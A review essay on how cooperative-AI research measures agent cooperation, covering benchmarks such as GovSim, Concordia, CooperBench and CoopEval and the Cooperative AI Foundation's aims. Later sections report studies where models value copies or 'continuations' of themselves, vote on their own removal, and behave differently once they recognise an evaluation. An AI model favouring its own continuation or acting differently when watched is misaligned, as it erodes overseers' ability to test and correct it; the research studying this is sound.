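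Overcooked is a video game in which players cook and deliver meals together in a cramped kitchen. Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version in 2019 and found that agents trained in self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents did better with people if they had trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. The designer therefore needed a description of people to build a good partner for them. Raiffa had made the same point about advice to negotiators. Newer benchmarks, such as *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which covers agents with mixed motives, still use both papers as points of reference.

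By 2026, researchers had several methods for training an agent to play with unknown partners, usually by exposing it to many different ones. Garrido-Merchán calls this approach a heuristic that is not guaranteed to converge on the best response. Most of the work also assumes that the partner has the same goal as the agent, so that cooperating is always right. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*.

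In one of the games used by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, two agents move around a grid with a goal in each corner and one in the centre. A corner pays only if both agents go there, and it is worth 1 or 0 to each of them depending on what that agent wants. The centre pays 0.2 to an agent that goes alone. An agent cooperates too much if it heads for a corner its partner has no reason to visit, and gets nothing, and it cooperates too little if it settles for 0.2 when both wanted the same corner. Average reward does not distinguish these mistakes, so the researchers also measured how much more often an agent pursued joint goals when its partner shared them. Their method, which learns separately which goal to pursue and how to reach it, beat the alternatives on reward and responded more to what the partner wanted. However, they tested it in only two small grid games, with one partner at a time,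 and each partner displayed a noisy signal of its goals, whereas a real stranger may have reasons to hide them.

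## What tests of language-model agents measure

Researchers train agents in Melting Pot only to play its games. Language models such as GPT and Claude, however, are products, and companies already deploy agents built on them. A researcher who has two of these models play a prisoner's dilemma is observing the systems that people use, or closely related ones.

The same experiment can easily be read in several ways. If a model defects in 80% of rounds, the result describes how that version of the model behaves with that prompt. A safety researcher might also take it as a warning about deployed agents, but would need evidence that the behaviour carries over to real tasks and does harm there. A developer might take it as a reason to change the prompt, but would first have to know which partners the agent will meet and whose payoff matters. Some researchers want to learn about people instead. According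 to *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, the chief goal of such work is to find out whether models can stand in for human subjects.

### Repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, asked how models behave when they meet the same partner again and again. Five models, all from 2023 or earlier, played 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. The score was

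$$\frac{\text{points the model earned}}{\text{points it would have earned if both players had served its interests}}$$

GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854. It scored 0.871 in games like the prisoner's dilemma but 0.798 in games like choosing between opera and football, where the players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones.

In the prisoner's dilemma that the team studied most closely, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A model's score is its points divided by the maximum of 10 a round, so steady mutual cooperation scores 0.8, and always defecting against a partner who always cooperates scores 1.

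One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected after that, earning 90 points to its partner's 10. If it had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 72 and its partner 82. By not returning to cooperation, GPT-4 raised its score on the team's measure from 0.72 to 0.9 but lowered the joint total from 154 to 100.

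Akata and colleagues call this behaviour selfish, but note that constant defection is the equilibrium when both players know the number of rounds. They conclude that models are not yet "truly social and well-aligned". Their score cannot support that conclusion, because it goes up when a model exploits its partner. The joint totals are more relevant, but a ten-round game for points is weak evidence of how a model treats its users.

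The criticism is more justified in the opera and football game, where GPT-4's behaviour also lowered its own score. When the players matched, one scored 10 and the other 7. With a partner that alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and matched only half the time. It averaged 5 a round but would have averaged 8.5 by taking turns. It could predict the alternation from the fifth round onwards but did not act on this. When the researchers made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns.

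They then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without this extra step. People who played against GPT-4 with the extra step coordinated more often in opera and football and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not measurably change. The team suggests building a similar step into products. This suggestion is their best-supported conclusion, at least for coordination tasks, because the experiment measured how well people did.

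### Unable or unwilling

*Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether a group of language-model agents can preserve a shared resource. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100, but the stock collapses if it drops below 5. If h is the stock and x the total catch, the stock holds steady or grows, up to that limit, when

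$$2(h-x)\ge h,\quad\text{that is,}\quad x\le \tfrac{h}{2}$$

Each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons and then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

The main score was the share of runs in which the resource lasted twelve months. GPT-4o scored highest of the fifteen models, at 53%, and most models scored zero. Survival is a rough measure of how well the group does, since agents that catch almost nothing also keep the lake full. Piatti and colleagues therefore also reported the size and equality of the catches.

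None of these measures explains why a group failed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, distinguishes an agent's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). An agent may empty the lake because it cannot work out the limit of 10 tons or because it knows the limit and ignores it, and better arithmetic would help only in the first case.

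Piatti and colleagues tested the models' skills separately to find the cause. Accuracy in calculating the sustainable catch accounted for 76% to 82% of the variation in survival time between models, depending on whether the question told the model to assume equal catches. They concluded that most failures came from an inability to think through the long-term effects of the agents' actions. The correlation fits that explanation but does not establish it, because models that are better at arithmetic are probably better at negotiating too.

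Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. They present this as a test of "universalization", the moral practice of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gives the agents the sustainable limit, so the agents may have just used that number. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study of coordination that uses GovSim, leaves the sentence out because the sentence supplies reasoning that the agents are supposed to produce themselves. A cleaner test would give some agents only the number and others only the moral question.

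### Concordia's definition of cooperative ability

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the Melting Pot approach to agents that talk. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* and define the ability the contest was meant to measure. They start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and add that an agent with cooperative intelligence must also be able to do this with a wide range of other players.

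Smith and colleagues restrict the tests to "cooperation-eliciting" settings, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. Without this restriction, a skilled swindler who did well in any group would also qualify.

In these settings, an agent that serves its own goals well also benefits its partners. One score seems to measure both how well the agent does, which is the designer's concern, and whether the outcome is good for the parties, but only because the organisers chose such settings. Imagine one agent that cares only about its own payoff and another that also cares about its partner's. In a game that gives each player 4 if both cooperate and 1 otherwise, both agents will cooperate with a willing partner and score 4. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates, the selfish agent takes 5 and leaves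 its partner with 0, while the considerate agent may settle for 3 each. The definition includes the first game but excludes the second, which could distinguish the two agents.

Concordia's definition therefore assumes that the prescriptive and welfare aims agree. It is still a sensible definition of a capability, because finding a deal that benefits everyone takes skill even when nobody has a reason to cheat. A high score is only weak evidence of an agent's propensity to cooperate when it would gain by cheating.

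Mutual gain is also a weak standard of welfare, because it doesn't specify how the parties divide the gain. One of the contest's scenarios involves haggling over fruit. Suppose a crate of apples is worth 2 coins to the seller and 5 to the buyer. At a price of 3.5, each gains 1.5; at 4.9, the seller gains 2.9 and the buyer 0.1. Smith and colleagues describe the score in two ways that treat these deals differently. In the main text, the score depends on the proportion of players who act cooperatively, which avoids comparing one player's welfare with another's. Both deals would then count equally. In the appendix, the ranking depends on agents' own average returns, and the seller gains almost twice as much at the higher price.

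The gain may also leave somebody outside the deal worse off. In another scenario, workers cooperate by going on strike, and their boss pays them higher wages as a result.

The restriction was a design goal that the contest only partly met. The organisers put some uncooperative players in the final scenarios, and they say only that defecting "typically" lowered an agent's returns.

All 25 teams had to build their agents around the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), and only five entries clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring skills such as persuasion or negotiation, which suggests that those scenarios were hard for the reasons the organisers intended. Persuasiveness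 most distinguished the top entries from the baseline, but an agent can also use it to get a partner to accept a bad deal.

Smith and colleagues conclude that current agents fall well short of reliable cooperation in unfamiliar settings. Their results support this for agents built on Gemma 2. They acknowledge that the model sometimes produced meaningless output and that several teams' agents had done much better in the practice scenarios. The contest cannot show whether a stronger model would have the same trouble.

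### Two programmers, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether coding agents can work together. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the straightforward ways of writing them conflict. The agents work in separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time, but neither sees the other's assignment. A task counts as a success only if the two agents' changes can be merged and the merged program passes the tests for both features.

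Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent writing both features. Letting the paired agents message each other reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or came too late, and the agents' changes sometimes did not match what they had said they would do.

This score suits its purpose. One designer controls both agents and they share the outcome, so the work belongs under the cooperative prescriptive aim. The single agent provides a natural baseline, much like the central planner that Garrido-Merchán recommends. The comparison supports the conclusion that splitting the work made these systems perform worse.

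Khatua and colleagues go further and argue that such agents lack the social intelligence to be good teammates, including for people. But no people took part as teammates, so they are assuming that working with people requires the same abilities as working with other agents, which the Overcooked experiments give reason to doubt. The working arrangement may also explain part of the gap, because these agents could not read each other's code or repair a failed merge, as human programmers usually can.

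### Agents told to maximise their own points

In a 2007 reply to Shoham and colleagues, Gordon added tasks to their list, including changing the game itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with language models. Six models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, under the original rules and under four kinds of change. In the first, players met the same partner repeatedly. In the second, they met new partners whose past moves they could see. In the third, they could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and in the fourth, they could sign a contract that required payments for certain moves.

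A contract can remove the dilemma. In the team's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract requiring a lone defector to pay the other player 2. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is then the better move whatever the other player does. In the experiment, the models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them.

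The table shows average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the team simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated meetings** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation (two versions)** | 0.23 and 0.32 | not calculated |
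| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that contracts and mediators work best. The score is a suitable basis for this conclusion because it measures how the players do as a group, and the same models played under every set of rules. The team proves that contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but in the experiment their results differed greatly, which the theory could not have shown. The last column is a limited test of stability because users could switch only among these six models. A new model designed to exploit the others might do better than any of them.

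Individual payoffs varied much more than the averages. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without its reasoning mode averaged 1.14, more than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Universal cooperation gives the highest possible total in all four games, so a player can earn more than 1 only if others earn less. A user choosing a model by its own payoff would prefer Gemini, but its higher payoff does not make it the most cooperative model.

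Tewolde and colleagues also present modern models' defection in the original games as a safety concern. All the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. But the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that the models can follow the instruction and work out what it implies. Researchers would have to leave the goal unspecified to learn about the models' propensities.

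### The case against more prisoner's dilemmas

*Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that experiments of this kind are a poor basis for judging whether AI agents will cooperate in the real world, partly because the games are too simple. More complex scenarios do not easily solve the problem, because they make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. CooperBench's tasks, for example, are realistic, but a failure can have many causes.

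Tilli also points out that small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. The classic games are probably in the training data, so a model may repeat text about the prisoner's dilemma and act differently in an unfamiliar situation.

Models may also not be strategic enough for "cooperation" and "defection" to describe their behaviour well. A model that cooperates because it didn't notice a chance to cheat could give false reassurance about its more capable successors. GovSim suggests that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that can't calculate the sustainable catch looks greedy. Models also sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and a textbook dilemma is easy to recognise.

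The proposed alternative is to study agents' properties separately. Researchers would find out how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and measure the extent to which a given agent has it. Tilli lists 27 properties in five groups: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitment, response to social norms, and strategic ability. The list includes altruism, deception, keeping commitments and resistance to exploitation. Tilli does not say which properties are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent is used.

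Many properties of agents involve both a capability and a propensity. For instance, an agent may be able to deceive but rarely do it. The difference affects what a test can predict. Tilli expects the propensities of current models to come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so these propensities may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes.

Tilli cites GovSim's finding about universalization as an example of research on how a property affects outcomes. The added sentence also contained the sustainable limit, so the example mainly shows that isolating a property takes as much care as designing a good game.

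Tilli also admits that many of the properties overlap, that researchers may have to redo earlier work if they defined an important property badly or left it out, and that an agent may show a property with some partners but not others. Tilli therefore still sees a use for simulated dilemmas, for checking whether agents with known properties produce the outcomes that researchers predicted.

### The newest results

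Later evidence has weakened the objection about strategic weakness the most. Tilli supports it with a 2024 study, but the models in *CoopEval* mostly justified their moves by their own payoffs and by what the other players would do. In the public goods game, where each player can let the others contribute, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least as good as any alternative. Their reasoning still had gaps. When players could see one another's past moves, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

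The objection that results depend on wording is just as strong for recent models. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had eight recent models govern a version of GovSim's lake by proposing laws and voting on them. In a separate test, models voted on a fixed law that would permanently remove one agent from the group. They approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on a single sentence added to the prompt. The added sentences had little effect when fish were plentiful and a large effect when the lake could not feed everyone. In another test, models approved a removal 8% of the time if the preview of the law named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time if the same removal would happen only in a later round.

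*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out why models cooperate. Perrault and Wilder told three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, that each instance of a model must earn credits to pay for its own computing and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. In one choice, the model has 9 credits and owes 10. It can take a task that pays 1 credit, just enough to keep it running, or shut down and let another instance earn 100.

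Perrault and Wilder inferred the models' motives by changing one feature of the situation at a time. If a model becomes more generous when future partners will see its choices, concern for its reputation is probably part of the reason. They also described the other instance as the model's "continuation" in one version and its "fork" in another, both times saying that it shared the model's entire history up to that point. Helping either one should be equally useful to the model, so treating them differently suggests that the model values them differently for their own sake.

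Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for other models less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 extra credits but almost never did so for a fork. It became more generous with credits when its choices were public. GLM's behavior was broadly similar. Fable valued nearly every partner's credits equally with its own, and publicity made little difference. Perrault and Wilder conclude that similar cooperation can come from different motives, since Sol responded partly to the prospect of repayment and Fable mostly did not.

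The pattern of choices supports this conclusion better than a single cooperation rate could, but the method depends on assumptions about how the models interpret the prompt. The word "continuation" might make Sol value the other instance more, or it might suggest that the experimenters expect a sacrifice. Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that models draw such inferences all the time, but add that the behaviour still counts if a model acts on the same inferences when it has real influence.

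In another condition, the models were told that they were in an evaluation that would run many times and measure success by the average credits a model earned. Sol and GLM then became much less generous, and Fable began to favour copies of itself. The models in *CoopEval* also had instructions about what counted as success, so this is further reason not to treat their defections as evidence of their propensities.

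In the basic version of the experiment, GLM mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation in 19% of responses, and Fable did so in 4%. Sol mentioned it in only 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. These figures are minimums for how often the models recognized a possible test, because even models that had just read that they were in an evaluation mentioned it less than half the time.

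Perrault and Wilder's study partly supports both sides. It uses artificial choices of the kind Tilli distrusts, yet it separates altruism from concern for reputation, two of the properties on Tilli's list. But altruism may not be a stable property that researchers can measure once, because Sol's generosity depended on who the partner was, whether others were watching and how the prompt described success. Perrault and Wilder doubt that their results would predict behaviour in new settings, and offer the experiment mainly as a method for later models. They expect those models to have more settled dispositions, because developers who want agents to work independently have reasons to train them that way.

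## What cooperative AI says it is for

The field behind many of these tests got its name in 2020, when Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that AI researchers should work directly on problems of cooperation. These are situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. Dafoe and colleagues thought a field's name should state its purpose, and pointed out that labels such as "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" leave out the social goal of the work.

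Shoham and colleagues complained that researchers in multi-agent learning often left their goals unstated. Cooperative AI is named after its goal, which seems to address that complaint, provided researchers in the field agree on what the goal is and how to tell whether they have reached it.

### Joint welfare, from two perspectives

Dafoe and colleagues wanted a "technically precise, problem-defined scope", so that the term "cooperative AI" would not come to cover everything good about AI. They defined the field both as research that tries to help people and machines improve their joint welfare and as any AI research that can help to solve problems of cooperation. The second definition is broader, since a model of why communities overfish could contribute to a solution even if its author only wants to explain what happens.

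Dafoe and colleagues called the narrower version "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. That is true when one outcome is better for everybody, but "joint welfare" can also include outcomes that leave somebody worse off. Suppose two agents have 3 each, and a new arrangement would give 10 to one and 1 to the other. By the Pareto standard this is not an improvement, because one agent loses. It is an improvement by Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, a weaker standard that Dafoe and colleagues also mention, because the winner could compensate the loser and still come out ahead, whether or not the compensation takes place. Even the Pareto standard does not determine which agreement is better when one is worth (8, 2), another is worth (5, 4), and the alternative is nothing for either agent.

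The paper is clearer about whose welfare a researcher might have in mind. From the individual perspective, the researcher wants one party to achieve its goals among other parties, usually by making it better at cooperating. From the planner perspective, the researcher wants a whole population to do well, usually by changing its rules or institutions. In congestion pricing, for example, the planner controls none of the drivers and can only change the conditions under which they choose, whereas the designer of a robot team writes every agent's program. The planner's task is close to that of changing the game, which Gordon added to the 2007 list.

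The same skill can look different from the two perspectives. In the paper's version of chicken, two drivers get 1 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1.5 and leaves the other with 0.5. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other will swerve, which prevents a crash and gives the committed driver the best possible result. A planner who adds up payoffs is indifferent between this outcome and both drivers swerving, since the total is 2 either way, but a planner who cares about equality prefers that both swerve. Dafoe and colleagues list understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as four things the field should study, and progress on any of them can serve one party or everyone.

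Dafoe and colleagues also wanted research to move away from games of pure conflict. The overwhelming majority of the 144 types of game with two players and two moves involve some common interest. Yet in papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning, 10 to 15% of citations of multi-agent work were to work on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. A count of possible games does not show which ones people face in real life, and Dafoe and colleagues offered only their belief that pure conflict is rare in real life too. The citation figures are better evidence that machine-learning researchers had neglected a large class of problems.

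Dafoe and colleagues cite the 2007 article by Shoham and colleagues once, among several references on multi-agent adaptation and learning. They do not discuss its list of aims, although their two perspectives partly overlap with it.

### Equilibria and failures

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) ask the narrower question of how advanced AI agents that each pursue their own objectives can come to cooperate. They think game theory is the most natural foundation, though they acknowledge that one could also run experiments or study how people cooperate.

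In their opening example, two AI agents jointly provide a service whose quality equals the lower of their two contributions. Each agent receives a payoff equal to that quality, plus a bonus of 4 for contributing the lower quality, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, the highest level, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. At every level above 0, an agent gains by going one level below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. With a thousand levels instead of eight, the bonus would be a tiny fraction of the range, so the agents would care almost entirely about quality, but the only equilibrium would still be 0.

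The example separates the standards. Humanity wants high quality but is not a player, so the welfare standard comes from outside the game. The equilibrium calculation shows which outcome is stable. Conitzer and Oesterheld add a descriptive claim, that typical learning algorithms that optimize only their own payoff would also reach this outcome.

Their proposed remedies mostly look for cooperative outcomes that are also equilibria. Some of these remedies are available only to software. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two copies of it always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches the 1% case. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defects earns 1.03 on average against it, while a matching copy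 earns 3.

Conitzer and Oesterheld apply the normative aim, in the equilibrium sense, to designers' choice of programs. They note that this approach requires rational designers and avoids the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason. They would also like a theory of agent learning and reasoning, so the equilibrium analysis is meant to support prescriptive work.

Other researchers started from the harm they wanted to prevent. In 2020 Jesse Clifton published an agenda on cooperation and conflict around transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), which Clifton helped to write, describes that agenda's priority as setting out promising research directions. The report itself explains how groups of AI agents can fail through miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate;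 conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, when agents cooperate although they should compete.

In a driving experiment that illustrates miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. All the drivers had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, so the failure rate is a sufficient measure of miscoordination.

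The standard for conflict is more debatable. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that somebody could gain without anybody losing. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection counts as conflict because both players could have had 3. If one player exploits the other and they get 5 and 0, the outcome does not count, however unfair it is, because any change that helped the victim would leave the exploiter worse off.

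Much of the report is descriptive. Hammond and colleagues recommend tests of how agents behave together and studies of how well those tests match real deployments. The descriptive aim requires this kind of comparison with the real world, which the simulations of 2017 lacked.

### What the funders pay for

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, funds and promotes research meant to raise the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". On its website, the foundation describes this benefit as its fundamental concern, because some advances in the field may not be good for everyone. Raising cooperative intelligence is therefore not enough to fulfil its mission.

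The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave the highest priority to understanding and evaluating agents' cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities. The foundation told applicants that projects in which all agents share the same objective were much less likely to score highly on impact, and that it would generally not consider work on aligning one agent to one person. It also preferred work with very large-scale benefits, such as tools for democratic decisions or ways to avoid severe military conflict, to narrower applications such as coordination between self-driving cars. Dafoe and colleagues had used self-driving cars as their first example of what cooperative AI could do.

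A year later the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British research agency, in offering up to 10 million dollars in research funding. The announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), lists four research areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity and commitments, and oversight of agents already in use. The work on networks is mainly descriptive, since its aim is to find out how groups of agents behave and fail. The work on infrastructure and oversight is prescriptive, but its users would often be platforms or regulators that did not design the agents.

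The detailed criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* allow a project to succeed by advancing scientific understanding or by improving people's ability to understand, evaluate or control risks. A project can therefore win funding with a good explanation but no new agent, or with a good control method but no new theory. The call credits earlier work going back to Marvin Minsky in 1986, including Clifton's agenda, but does not list the 2007 article.

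| | Question asked | Measure of success | Whose good counts | Aims served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dafoe and colleagues** | How can AI help people, machines and organisations cooperate? | Higher joint welfare | One party or a whole population, depending on the perspective | Prescriptive and welfare, some descriptive |
| **Conitzer and Oesterheld** | How can agents with their own objectives reach cooperation? | Cooperative outcomes that are also equilibria | The players, and humanity in the opening example | Equilibrium, in support of prescriptive |
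| **Hammond and colleagues** | How do groups of advanced agents fail? | Mechanisms identified and backed by examples | The parties, or society where agents should compete | Descriptive and welfare, some prescriptive |
| **Cooperative AI Foundation, mission** | What would improve AI's cooperative intelligence? | Long-term improvements that would not happen otherwise | Everyone | Prescriptive and welfare |
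| **Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 grants** | Which projects address cooperation problems involving AI? | Expected benefit on a very large scale | Humanity | Descriptive, prescriptive and welfare |
| **Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, 2026 call** | How can people understand and control risks from agents with different owners? | Scientific understanding or better control of risks | Society | Descriptive and prescriptive |

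### Six definitions from one paper

Newcomers to the field have found its purpose hard to pin down. In a forum post, *Cooperative AI*, a member of the foundation's staff listed six descriptions collected while preparing for the job interview:

- studying problems of cooperation and innovating in AI to help solve them
- helping people and machines improve their joint welfare
- any AI research that can help to solve problems of cooperation
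- building agents with the capabilities needed for cooperation
- building tools that foster cooperation among people or machines
- doing AI research for insight into problems of cooperation

All six descriptions come from the 2020 paper by Dafoe and colleagues. They conflict less than they seemed to the staff member, who first took the variety for a failure of communication and then decided that the field was too new to have an agreed definition. The last three are the central goals in the paper's summary, and the other three describe the field as a whole. A researcher could accept all six and still need to say which goal a particular project serves. For instance, building agents is prescriptive, while research for insight is often descriptive.

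The definition of cooperative intelligence is a harder problem, because the foundation's mission depends on it. The staff member prefers nearly the same version as the Melting Pot contest's organisers used: the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. To turn this into a score, a researcher would need something like

$$\text{Score}=\sum_{e,p} w(e,p)\,f\big(V(e,p),\,W(e,p)\big)$$

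Here V is how well the agent achieves its own goals in environment e with partners p, and W is social welfare in the same situation. The weight w sets how much each situation matters, and f combines V and W into one number. The definition does not specify w or f, how to calculate W, or whom to include in it.

Suppose an agent can choose among three deals. The first gives it 5 and its partner 0, the second gives them 3 each, and the third gives it 2 and its partner 5. If they make no deal, each gets 1. If the agent considers only its own payoff, it picks the first deal. If it must also leave its partner no worse off than with no deal, it picks the second. If it wants the highest total, it picks the third. An agent that maximizes its own payoff plus some multiple of the total never picks the second deal as a compromise. It picks the first when the multiple is below 1.5 and the third when it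 is above.

The wording of the definition fits the second deal best, since the agent does well and its partner gains too. But the first deal could also meet the definition, because it raises the total from 2 to 5 and so promotes social welfare on a utilitarian reading, even though the partner would have been better off without a deal.

The word "ability" causes another difficulty. The staff member suggests that cooperative intelligence is the capability needed to reach a better collective outcome in a social dilemma. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent that fully understands the game will defect, however skilled it is at reaching its own goals. It would cooperate only if it cared about its partner or if somebody changed the game, for example by offering a contract. Skill helps with negotiating the contract but does not make the agent care. A reader who replied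 to the post discussed traits such as integrity, which lie somewhere between abilities and values, and suggested that an AI that is best at building trust probably can't also be the best at lying.

The foundation's website gives another definition of cooperative intelligence, as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, with no reference to the agent's own goals. It adds that further research is needed to "fully conceptualise and define these skills". Elsewhere on the page, cooperative capabilities are those that raise social welfare in many environments. By that wording, nobody can classify a skill as cooperative without knowing its effects, and the claim that cooperative capabilities raise welfare becomes true by definition.

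### Boundaries are not aims

The funding rules are good evidence that the field has become more precise. They favor work on agents with different objectives, which moves the field away from team games and makes it hard to avoid asking whose payoff counts.

Excluding work on one agent and one person has a similar effect. Dafoe and colleagues explain this exclusion by distinguishing vertical from horizontal coordination. Alignment is vertical, because the machine should do what its owner wants. Cooperative AI is mainly horizontal, because it deals with several parties whose preferences all matter and takes those preferences as given. The staff member gives a reason to study horizontal coordination separately, which is that two groups can each have a perfectly aligned system and the systems can still produce an outcome that is bad for both.

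These rules define which situations the field studies but leave open what researchers should do in them. In a mixed-motive game, one researcher may describe how agents behave, another may look for stable strategies, and a third may try to raise one agent's reward. All three would satisfy the rule about different objectives. The separate funding areas give more guidance, because understanding a network, building its infrastructure and controlling it lead to different products that need different tests.

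The unsettled definitions don't necessarily mean the field is confused, because a field can have several aims as long as its researchers state which one they are pursuing. Dafoe and colleagues described a research field as a bet on which conversations will be productive. A loose definition is harmless when researchers use it to decide whom to invite to a workshop, but it does damage when they use it to rank agents, as the Melting Pot contest did, because a ranking requires choices that the definition leaves open. The foundation candidly admitted that more work is needed, but in June 2026 it was still describing its mission in terms of cooperative intelligence.

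### Cooperation as a process

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use "cooperation" to mean the negotiation through which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. Competition can be part of this process if it leads to good results. They reject the idea that cooperation is an ability developers can add to an agent.

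In one imagined scenario, three AI booking services make phantom reservations on a Friday evening in San Francisco to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs react to the apparent demand. Although each program has done what its designer asked, hundreds of people cannot get a table while fully booked restaurants have empty ones.

Trivedi and colleagues criticise a "solipsistic" way of building AI, in which developers assume that the world does not react to the system, that training conditions will continue after release, and that other agents are objects to predict rather than parties with plans of their own. In practice, people change their habits, organisations change their rules, and other programs are retrained, so a system that does well in testing can do badly in use.

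The Stackelberg game from the 2007 article shows how. Suppose the column player has always chosen Right. On past data, Down earns the row player 4 and Up earns 3, so training favours Down. After release, the column player responds to Down by moving to Left, and the row player's payoff falls to 2. If it had played Up, it would have kept its 3. Trivedi and colleagues call this property "self-undermining". If θ stands for the system's settings, J for its performance after release and πⱼ for another agent's strategy, then

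$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{others unchanged}}+\underbrace{\sum_j\frac{\partial J}{\partial\pi_j}\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{others adapt}}$$

Training on old data improves the first term. If the others adapt in ways that hurt the system enough, the second term outweighs the first and performance falls.

Trivedi and colleagues give two independent reasons why building a more capable system to predict the adaptations would not be enough. First, the prediction may be impossible, because nobody has data on a world that already contains the new system, people react to forecasts about themselves, and there are too many combinations of people, institutions and programs to model. The second reason is legitimacy. Even if a system could predict everyone's responses, people in an open society are entitled to contest decisions that affect them, and they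 may resist or withdraw from arrangements imposed without their participation.

Some mistakes may also be hard to reverse. If a powerful system pushes society from a good equilibrium to a bad one, habits and infrastructure can keep society there. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want tests in which the other parties adapt to the system, institutions that developers design along with the AI, and systems that preserve people's ability to make their own decisions.

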